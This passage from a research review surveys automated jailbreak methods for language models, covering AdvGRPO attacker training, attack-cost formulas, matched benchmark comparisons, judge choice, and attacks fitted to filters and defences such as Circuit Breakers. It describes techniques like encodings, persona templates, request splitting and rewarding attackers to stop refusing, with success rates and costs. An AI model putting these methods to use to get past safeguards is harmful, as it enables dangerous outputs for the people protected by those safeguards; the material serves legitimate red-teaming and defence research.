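Bullwinkel and colleagues use similar checks. Their attacker sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt, so they remove the reward for prompts formatted like an answer, for example with headings and numbered lists. They also use a different judge in their final tests than in training, as Chen and colleagues do for RLbreaker. Beutel and colleagues call the gaming of judges an open problem.

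### AdvGRPO's attackers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft introduced AdvGRPO in June 2026. It can train an attacker alone or together with a defender. The attacker first learns to write single prompts and then to hold conversations, in which it sees each of the target's answers before writing the next message. Every turn has its own reward, so the attacker can learn which messages helped.

AdvGRPO rewards the attacker both for the target's answer and for its own prompt, which has to stay on topic, follow the assigned strategy and read well. If the two rewards were simply added, the one that varies more would dominate. AdvGRPO therefore calculates a separate advantage for each, as in ordinary GRPO, and then adds them, giving the prompt's advantage half the weight of the answer's. The attacker can still learn when every attack in a group fails, because the prompts can differ in quality.

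The researchers trained three attackers against GPT-4.1 on requests from AdvBench, then tested them on other AdvBench requests and on HarmBench, in conversations of up to five turns. Each pair of numbers is the success rate on AdvBench followed by the rate on HarmBench.

| Attacker | Format | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single prompt | 15.8% / 29.0% | 72.5% / 69.5% |
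| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversation | 27.5% / 37.0% | 90.0% / 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | Single prompt | 0.0% / 0.5% | 79.1% / 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Single prompt | 23.3% / 33.0% | 79.1% / 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Conversation | 59.1% / 60.0% | 90.0% / 91.0% |

At first, the reasoning model almost always failed because its safety training led it to refuse or censor itself while planning the attack. A third reward, for plans that stayed committed to the task, overcame this within about ten training steps. Beutel and colleagues had started from a model without safety training to avoid such refusals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker.

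Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the same instructions to several models whose safety training had been removed by other methods. The best of these, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded on 52.5% of AdvBench requests in conversation, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary version.

The strongest competing method was SEMA, which also trains its attacker with GRPO. SEMA's attacker writes all its messages before seeing any of the target's replies. The table shows how the AdvGRPO and SEMA attackers, both based on Qwen2.5-14B, performed against GPT-4.1 and three models that the AdvGRPO attacker had not encountered in training.

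| Target | AdvGRPO: AdvBench / HarmBench | SEMA: AdvBench / HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% / 91.0% | 92.5% / 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8% / 82.0% | 93.3% / 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% / 88.5% | 90.8% / 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3% / 86.0% | 96.6% / 75.5% |

AdvGRPO's high success rates carried over to unseen targets and to unseen requests from HarmBench, where it beat SEMA every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because an attacker that sees the target's replies can adapt, while SEMA may have learned fixed plans that suit AdvBench.

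The paper does not report the untrained attacker's results on these new targets, so it is less clear how much of the success on them comes from training. All three targets are also small open-weight models, and an attacker that can succeed against GPT-4.1 might be expected to succeed against them. The results are weak evidence about newer closed models or services with filters.

### Training attacker and defender together

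An attacker gains little from more training against a fixed target once it has found a trick that works. In joint training, the defender learns to resist that trick, so the attacker has to find another. AdvGRPO repeatedly updates the attacker ten times and then the defender ten times. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's reward for the same answer. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it is rewarded for answering these helpfully because it could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

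When the attacker and defender both begin joint training untrained, the defender soon wins because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly every attack then fails, and the attacker has too few successes to learn from. AdvGRPO therefore begins joint training with an attacker that has already learned to write single prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defenders with two earlier methods. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains two models by comparing pairs of outputs, and its developers reported that GRPO had been unstable for this purpose. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first four columns show attack success rates, where lower is better. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark that the defender answered.

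| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

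AdvGame's defender was safer on most tests, but it refused nearly a fifth of one set of harmless requests. AdvGRPO's defenders refused far fewer, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. But on a second set of harmless requests, the AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8%, down from 99.2% before training and below AdvGame's 94.4%.

The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all four tests, though each AdvGRPO row comes from a single training run. In a separate experiment with three runs per setting, leaving out the attacker's head start raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%. This difference is only suggestive because the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

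*TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third role to joint training, an evaluator that scores the defender's answers. It also penalises the attacker for repeating itself. AdvGRPO has no such penalty, and its attacker's narrow range may have left gaps in the defence. The public "Do Anything Now" prompts still succeeded against AdvGRPO's defender on 24% of requests, probably because it had trained mostly against requests framed as fiction.

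## What each kind of attack costs

A copied jailbreak prompt requires almost nothing from its user, while an attacker model may need thousands of training queries before it writes its first useful prompt. Success rates don't reflect this difference. The requirements are also hard to compare because each kind of attack uses different resources.

### Five units

| Unit | Attacks that use a lot of it | What it leaves out |
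|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs | GCG and other token searches | Human work and the risk of detection |
| Queries to the target | Best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning | Work on the attacker's own machines |
| Calls to helper models, such as an attacker model or a judge | PAIR, TAP | The target's own computing |
| Human hours | Hand-written prompts | Everything a program does |
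| Dollars | Any | Unpaid work, such as prompts that people share for free |

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for FLOPs as a common unit for comparing attacks. The number of operations does not depend on the hardware, and an analyst can convert it into time, energy or money. The paper compares this count to the "work factor" in traditional computer security, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. The unit works less well for closed models, because outsiders don't know how many parameters those models have.

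An attack can be cheap but require many queries. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack called BPJ cost about $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and took about 660,000 queries, at a twentieth of a cent each. Many attackers could afford that, but each query gives a provider that monitors its accounts a chance to notice the attack.

### One-off costs and repeated costs

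A simple formula separates the cost of developing an attack from the cost of using it:

cost per successful request = F/M + c/p

F is the one-off cost, and M is the number of successful requests it serves. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so if attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success.

The table applies this to invented numbers. The attacker in the first row spends $1,000 worth of time writing a prompt that works on many requests, and the second copies that prompt. The third runs a new token search for every request, and the fourth first spends $500 training an attacker model.

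| Attack | F | c | p | Cost if M = 1 | If M = 100 | If M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused prompt, for its writer | $1,000 | $0.01 | 0.5 | $1,000.02 | $10.02 | $0.12 |
| Reused prompt, for a copier | $0 | $0.01 | 0.5 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| New suffix for each request | $0 | $2 | 0.5 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Trained attacker | $500 | $0.02 | 0.4 | $500.05 | $5.05 | $0.10 |

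For a single request, the new suffix is the cheapest attack that doesn't rely on someone else's work. The trained attacker becomes cheaper after 127 successful requests. A developer can raise the cost per success of a reusable attack by blocking it early, which lowers M. For example, if the writer's prompt stops working after 50 successes, each success has cost $20.02.

The formula must be applied carefully when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the requests and 0.01 for the other half, and an attempt costs one cent. An attacker who tries every request once pays about 4 cents per success, mostly on the easy half. An attacker who needs an answer to every request pays an average of 51 cents per request, because each hard one takes about 100 attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that difficulty varied by subject on one safety-trained model, where the compute needed for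 a 50% success rate differed about fivefold between categories of harm.

### GCG's compute bill

In its usual form, GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidate suffixes at each, which makes 256,000 evaluations. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. If the request, suffix and target opening come to about 100 tokens and the model has 7 billion parameters, one evaluation takes

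2 × 100 × 7 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹² operations

and the whole search takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. That is as much computing as the same model would need for about 85,000 ordinary exchanges of 300 tokens each.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 500 gradient calculations add only 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 0.6%. Nearly all the computation goes into checking candidates, so Probe Sampling, which screens them with less computation, can save much more than a more efficient gradient calculation could.

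A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the search in about an hour. Assuming it rents for $2 an hour, each attempt costs about $2, as shown in the table above. This is a maximum, since many versions of GCG stop early once the loss is low enough.

A universal suffix moves this expense from c to F. Optimising one suffix on 25 requests costs up to 25 times as much, or about $50 at the same prices. If the suffix then produces 1,000 successful answers, the optimisation costs 5 cents per answer.

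### Comparing attacks under a fluency limit

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks on ten open-weight models. They counted FLOPs the same way for every attack, including those of any attacker model or judge used in the search. They also limited how unnatural a prompt could be.

The fluency filter measures perplexity from how often pairs of tokens occur together in a trillion tokens of text. It blocks a prompt if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity of 38,276 or more, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. All the models received Llama 2's system message, which tells them to answer safely.

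The researchers then adapted each attack to the filter. GCG, for example, shortlisted only replacements that passed it. The table gives average success rates on 300 HarmBench requests. BEAST builds a suffix token by token with beam search.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
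| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all the attacks that use nonsense suffixes when they were not adapted to it. After adaptation, random search and GCG still did better than the methods designed to produce readable text. Jain and colleagues had found that requiring fluency weakened GCG much more, but their windowed filter was stricter. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their threshold to pass only 95% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even the looser filter burdens honest users who write in other languages, as it rejected 38% of requests translated into French and 69% of those translated into Finnish.

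The filter also increased the computation the attack needed. In a test on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, random search without a filter had a 90% success rate and took a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. With the filter, the success rate fell to 62% and the median rose to 5.2 × 10¹⁶. A filter that used Llama 2 itself to measure perplexity gave the same 62% success rate but raised the median to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, more than four times as many operations. Boreiko and colleagues regard this extra protection as false security, because it slows the search without making the model more resistant to attack. It may still be worthwhile against attackers with small budgets.

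The study measured compute the same way for every attack but didn't give each attack the same amount. Random search could take up to 100,000 steps, while PAIR had 20 conversations of three rounds each. PAIR's low success rate may therefore be partly due to how few attempts it was allowed.

Boreiko and colleagues also warn that their count leaves out the work of discovering an attack. A list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, however long people had taken to write them. Random search and AutoDAN both start from existing prompts, so the count leaves out part of their F. The researchers argue that such prompts have limited value because developers will probably patch them. But developers don't always do this, since FAR.AI got an old DeepSeek jailbreak to work on a newer DeepSeek model.

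### A comparison in which templates were cheapest

Ehghaghi and colleagues reached a different ranking. They compared GCG and PAIR with an attack that picks one of eight known templates at random for each attempt, and allowed each attack at most ten steps. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack first succeeded on half of 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

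| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

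Templates needed the least compute on every model, but this count again leaves out the work of writing them. GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, which makes 1,280 evaluations, or 0.5% of the usual 256,000. The results therefore show which attack works best on a small compute budget, but they are weak evidence of what GCG can achieve with a full one. Boreiko and colleagues gave GCG its usual budget, but they used a protective system message that may have weakened PAIR.

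Some defences made one attack require more resources and another require fewer. The extra safety training that turned Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-4B-SafeRL increased the resources PAIR needed but made GCG much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used only natural-language attacks, so it did not prepare the model for the strings GCG generates.

They also report that moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one increased the compute needed for GCG 20-fold, but only 2.8-fold for templates. This difference is partly due to how they count compute. A larger target takes more compute to run, and GCG runs it more than 100 times per step. A template attempt runs it once, and then a separate judge model reads about 2,000 tokens. By their formula, the judge accounts for about nine-tenths of the compute in a template attempt on the 7-billion-parameter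 model, and the judge's compute barely depends on the target's size. The larger model did resist GCG better, but by less than a factor of 20.

An attacker can use less compute by searching on a small model and relying on the attack to transfer to a larger one. Suffixes built on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B after ten steps.

### Should a success count for less if it took more queries?

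In October 2026, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed a way to combine success and cost in one number. They argue that every extra query gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. Each request therefore gets the score

max(0, S − w · (K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, N is the most that the attack may use, and w sets the size of the penalty. They choose w = 0.2, so a success always scores between 0.8 and 1. The final result is the average over all requests.

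They tested GCG, PAIR and PAP. PAP rewrites a request once in a persuasive form, so it makes no extra queries. The table shows the ordinary success rate followed by the adjusted one.

| Target | GCG, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 steps | PAP, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% / 45.3% | 17.0% / 13.6% | 16.2% / 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% / 39.0% | 31.0% / 24.8% | 25.0% / 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% / 45.1% | 60.0% / 48.0% | 60.8% / 60.8% |

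One problem with the penalty is that it depends on the share of its own query budget (N) that an attack uses, rather than on the number of queries. With N = 20, a success after 19 extra queries loses 0.18 points. With N = 250, it loses about 0.001 points, although the provider would have had just as many chances to detect the queries. Doubling the permitted budget cuts the penalty for a given number of queries to a quarter.

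The shape of the penalty doesn't fit the argument about detection either. If each extra query has an independent 1% chance of exposing the attacker, the risk is 10% after ten queries and 63% after 100. With N = 250, the metric deducts only 0.03% after ten and 3.2% after 100. A penalty that starts slowly would suit a monitor that ignores a few suspicious messages and reacts to a long run of them, but that monitor would respond to the number of messages, not the share of the attacker's budget used.

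A GCG attack may run without any provider seeing its queries. When the attack relies on transfer, the closed model's provider sees only the finished suffix. The metric also counts each GCG step as one query, though a step may involve hundreds of evaluations.

Each of PAIR's adjusted scores is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate, so every success received the largest possible penalty. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their tests. The adjusted scores therefore don't show how early PAIR succeeded, although Chao and colleagues had found that most of its successes came in the first two rounds.

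The choice of w can also change which attack scores higher. On Mistral, PAIR falls from six points ahead of PAP to 0.2 points behind when w is 0.2, but it would stay ahead if w were below about 0.19. Menon and Cheng give no evidence for setting w to 0.2 rather than any other value. The metric also misses much of the cost that c/p includes, because failed requests score zero whether they took one query or 250.

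Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside their own, and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how well real monitors detect these queries. Until someone does, it seems better to report the number of queries directly, as Hong and colleagues do in their matched evaluation.

### FAR.AI's price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures a model's resistance to attack in dollars. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested four closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It collected 67 techniques, such as role play, fake authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

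An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the 72 requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Because testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on 24 others, and they ran only the attacks that passed both stages on all 72.

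| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In cybersecurity alone, the figure for Grok was $24. These are estimates of F, the cost of finding an attack, not of the cost per successful request. If an attacker spent $58 finding a jailbreak and used it for 1,000 successful requests, the search would add about 6 cents to the cost of each.

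The $58 is an average. Timm and colleagues divided their total spending on Grok, about $3,700, by the 63 attacks they found. A real attacker might stop at the first success, so they also estimated the cost for someone who tests random attacks one at a time, drops the weak ones early and confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests. This estimate also accounts for successful attacks that are near-copies of each other. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $206 in cybersecurity and $102 in the chemical domain, its cheapest. The corresponding figures for Gemini are $581 and $307. The order of the models is the same under both methods, but the $24 figure depends on the method used.

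For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,000 is a lower limit because random search found no universal attacks. If 0.3% of random attacks were universal, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to test several hundred on average to find one. The second method gives the same limit of $14,200 whenever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. This limit depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of a particular model, and the real cost could be far higher.

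According to the technical report, neither random nor expert attacks included a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. This also contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which states that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

The dollar figures omit several things:

- They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the work of collecting the techniques and writing the program. They also put no price on the expert's time, though expertise raised the share of universal attacks on Grok from 6% to 77%.
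- They exclude attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as PAIR, GCG and BPJ. AISI's $330 attack shows that an adaptive method can be cheap even against a strong filter, though it used a very large number of queries.
- The judges looked for specific and relevant instructions but did not check whether they were correct. In a comparison with human markers, they missed 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of other answers, so the number of universal attacks may be too low.

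FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results. For newer models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, reports p, the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons requests, p was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 18 and 71 attempts per success. At the same price per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about four times as much to jailbreak. These figures are for single successes, so they can't show whether a universal jailbreak has become more expensive since July.

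## Success rates under matched tests

PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in its own paper and on none in the paper that introduced TAP. In *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded on 48% of requests to the same model. The method was the same, but *JailbreakRadar* used a different judge and different requests, 31% of which Llama 2 answered without any attack. A ranking based on published success rates could therefore place PAIR near the bottom or much higher, depending on the paper.

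A matched test runs every attack on the same models and requests and scores all the answers with the same judge. Researchers still have to choose a budget for each attack, and the attacks work so differently that no budget is equal for all of them. Chu and colleagues allowed 50 rewrites per request for attacks that use a language model and 500 steps for GCG.

### Twenty attacks on the same 100 requests

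In the 2026 version of their review, Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models. They accessed six of the models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, only through an API, and ran the other five, all small open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B, on their own machines. They ran the 16 attacks that need only black-box access on all 11 models. The other four attacks, including GCG, need the model's weights. Newer releases have superseded the leading models in this test.

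The researchers tested 300 candidate requests on 29 models without any attack, then kept the 50 that the models answered most often and the 50 that they answered least often. For many of the 100 requests, an attack can therefore raise the success rate only a little. In the main test, requests without an attack already succeeded 10.3% of the time on the interface models and 36.0% on the local ones.

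The table shows the average success rates of the attacks in each group. In each pair, the first number is the rate without a defence and the second is the average over the defences in the study. "Calls" is the mean number of model calls the software logged per request.

| Kind of attack | Interface models | Calls | Local models | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or rewriting by a language model (PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and two others) | 24.9% / 11.8% | 3.8 | 40.5% / 23.9% | 2.4 |
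| Encoding, translation or code | 31.2% / 14.0% | 2.5 | 36.2% / 19.3% | 2.4 |
| Splitting the request or hiding its aim | 26.4% / 9.6% | 2.0 | 35.7% / 20.1% | 3.4 |
| Fixed opening for the answer | 12.0% / 3.7% | 1.0 | 26.8% / 15.6% | 1.0 |
| White-box optimisation (GCG and three others) | – | – | 42.3% / 20.9% | 59.3 |

Among the black-box attacks, encoding attacks have the highest success rates on the interface models and language-model search attacks have the highest on the local ones, but each lead depends on a single attack. With defences in place, the encoding group is 2.3 points ahead of the next group on the interface models. Excluding CodeChameleon, which hides the request inside a programming task, puts it 1.7 points behind. On the local models, the search group leads by 3.9 points but falls 2.0 points behind if GPTFuzzer is excluded. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 84.6% of requests to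 the local models without a defence, while the other four attacks in its group succeeded on between 27% and 32%.

Results varied even more among the white-box attacks. The best one, which fills the prompt with examples, succeeded on 72.2% of requests. GCG succeeded on only 8.2%, far below the 36.0% for asking plainly, so its suffixes lowered the success rate overall. This may be because Hong and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with a batch size of 1. If that means one candidate per step, GCG checked at most 500 suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in a usual run.

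An average over attacks can also hide a model's main weakness. The 16 black-box attacks succeeded on an average of 4.7% of requests to GPT-5.2, but GPTFuzzer succeeded on 41.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 11.0%, but CodeChameleon succeeded on 68.0%. An attacker who can try several methods cares about the highest rate, and the most successful method differs from model to model.

The logged call counts are a poor measure of how much work each attack did. Each attack's own code returns the count, and some counts include calls to the attacker model or the judge as well as to the target. PAIR revises its prompts repeatedly, yet its log shows exactly 1.0 call per request on both groups of models. GCG's log shows an average of 16.4 despite its 500 steps. Either these searches stopped very early or the log leaves out much of what they did. PAIR's success rate on the interface models was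 10.0%, no better than making the request directly, which would fit a search that hardly ran.

The main results come from a single run, in which GPTFuzzer succeeded on 97% of requests with Qwen3-8B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. In three further runs on the same requests, it averaged 93.7% with Qwen3-8B and 100% with Llama-3.1-8B, which reverses the order of the two models. Differences of a few points between attacks in this study are therefore weak evidence that one attack is more successful than another.

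Success rates measured with defences in place also need careful reading, because a defence can lower them by blocking harmless answers. An output filter protected the interface models most, cutting the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. Hong and colleagues' version of the filter blocks any answer that contains none of its refusal phrases, even if the answer is harmless, so few services could use it. Another defence, which routes each request according to its apparent intent, cut the rate on the local models from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points.

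### The effect of the attacker model

The success rate of an attack that relies on an attacker model depends partly on that model. Hong and colleagues showed this with ABJAttack, which has the attacker model turn the request into a description of a character and then asks the target to analyse it. They kept the target (Qwen3-8B), the requests and the judge the same and changed only the attacker model. ABJAttack succeeded on 27% of requests with Qwen3-8B attacking itself, 42% with GPT-5.2 as the attacker, 44% with GPT-4o-mini and 61% with Vicuna-13B.

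Vicuna is the oldest of the four models and far less capable than GPT-5.2, but it never refused to write an attack. GPT-5.2 refused 14% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 12%. Refusals explain only part of the gap, since GPT-5.2 succeeded on just 49% of the requests for which it wrote an attack.

The four attacker models also succeeded on different sets of requests. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 had only 18 successes in common, and at least one of the four models succeeded on 88% of the requests, partly because there were four attempts instead of one. A paper that reports a success rate for "ABJAttack" without naming the attacker model omits a choice that can change the rate by up to 34 percentage points.

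### Failed attacks that look like safety

An attack can lower the rate of harmful answers. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to an average of 24.8% after the black-box attacks had rewritten them. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model, which returned nothing when given a request hidden in Python code.

Hong and colleagues separate the two effects by following each request through both conditions. The success rate under attack is

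plain rate + newly harmful − no longer harmful

where "newly harmful" is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully only after the attack, and "no longer harmful" is the share that it answered harmfully only before. The averages over the 16 black-box attacks are:

| | Plain rate | Newly harmful | No longer harmful | Rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface models | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |
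| Local models | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |

The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones about as often on the local models as on the interface models, with a difference of 0.8 points that is within the margin of error. The overall rate of harmful answers on the local models rose by less than a point because the attacks also prevented harmful answers to about a fifth of the requests that these models would otherwise have answered harmfully.

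A low success rate on a small model may therefore mean that the model could not follow the prompt, and a more capable successor might. In an early example, GPT-4 could read Base64 when GPT-3.5 could not. But Hong and colleagues' "no longer harmful" figure includes more than misunderstandings. In one of the four cases they describe, Phi-4 answered the plain request but explicitly refused the disguised one, perhaps because the disguise looked suspicious. They don't report how often each kind of case occurred, so the share that comes from misunderstanding is unknown.

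### The same answers, marked against different requests

Some judges receive the request as well as the answer. When an attack has rewritten the request, the verdict can depend on which version the judge receives. Hong and colleagues had the classifier from the HarmBench test set mark the saved answers from the ABJAttack experiment twice, once with the original request and once with the full attack prompt. The last column gives the verdicts of the study's main judge, a GPT-4.1-mini model that receives only the answer.

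| Attacker model | HarmBench, with attack prompt | HarmBench, with original request | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (97 completed runs) | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |

The two HarmBench columns use the same classifier and answers but differ by 71 to 87 percentage points. The choice of request also affects the ranking. Vicuna is the best attacker model in two columns and third in the other.

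In the onion soup example, suppose an attack describes a secretive chef and asks the cooking assistant to analyse the chef's character, and the assistant writes a page about the chef's habits. A judge shown the attack prompt would count this as a success because the assistant did what a suspicious prompt asked, while a judge shown "How do I make onion soup?" instead would correctly count it as a failure because the response contains no recipe. But if the assistant gives most of the recipe while describing how the chef works, the second judge may miss it because the response doesn't answer the original question directly. Hong and colleagues found real cases of both errors.

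Hong and colleagues chose the answer-only judge because it can't confuse the attack prompt with the answer. But it checks for potentially harmful material without taking the request into account, so it can count an answer as a success even when the material is of no use for that request. They have not yet compared any of the judges with human markers. The 61% for Vicuna could be well above the share of requests on which the attack got real help.

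The choice of judge can also change whether a defence appears to work. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points when measured with the answer-only judge. It lowered the rate by 0.8 points, within the margin of error, when measured with the HarmBench classifier, and by 2.0 points when measured with a list of refusal phrases.

### Which attacks keep working behind filters

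Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, then added eight defences, mostly filters. All nine models are now old: the newest is DeepSeek-V3, and the others include GPT-4, PaLM 2 and three generations of Llama. The table shows some of the attacks. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that checks the input for jailbreak text.

| Attack | Starts from a human-written jailbreak | No defence | Prompt-Guard alone | All eight defences |
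|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public persona prompt ("AIM") | yes | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search | yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | no | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD-Attack | no | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | no | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | no | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | no | 63% | 57% | 36% |

Random search with a template, the strongest attack when no defence was in place, failed completely against one small classifier. All the attacks that started from a human-written jailbreak did about as badly. Such prompts are long and share much of their wording, so a classifier trained on a few of them detects the rest. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for every request, while DrAttack splits the request into parts and replaces its sensitive words with harmless-looking ones. The prompts from these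 three attacks have less in common, and the filters caught fewer of them.

Using gradients makes no consistent difference to success rates in matched tests. GCG and COLD-Attack both use them, but COLD-Attack's fluent text got past all eight defences 17% of the time, compared with 2% for GCG's nonsensical text. A perplexity filter alone cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% and left COLD-Attack's unchanged.

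The remaining success rates may still overstate what the attacks add. Without any attack, the nine models answered 42% of the questions. They answered 94% of those about failing to disclose the use of AI, 86% of those about political activities and 3% of those about illegal activities. Chu and colleagues' comparison of defences leaves out the questions in their original form, so some of PAIR's 16% may come from questions that would have passed the filters without an attack. The averages for GCG, COLD-Attack and AutoDAN cover only the five models whose weights the researchers could use.

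The 0% success rates, on the other hand, may be too low, because they come from testing existing attacks against a model with a filter added. An attacker who knew about the filter could write a new template or add the filter's verdict to the search. The success rate of Boreiko and colleagues' random search recovered from 0% to 82% when they adapted it to a perplexity filter.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

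In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues studied this kind of attacker by designing an attack for each of 12 published defences. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks came from four families, which were gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people.

The reinforcement-learning attacker had no safety training. It made five attempts in each session and received the target's reply and a score after each one. GRPO updated its weights across sessions. The search attack kept a pool of earlier attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new ones based on the best and most varied of these. This attack used up to 800 queries. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, and the tests of the other ten used prompt injection.

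| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimised safety instruction | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on attacks | Search | 96% |
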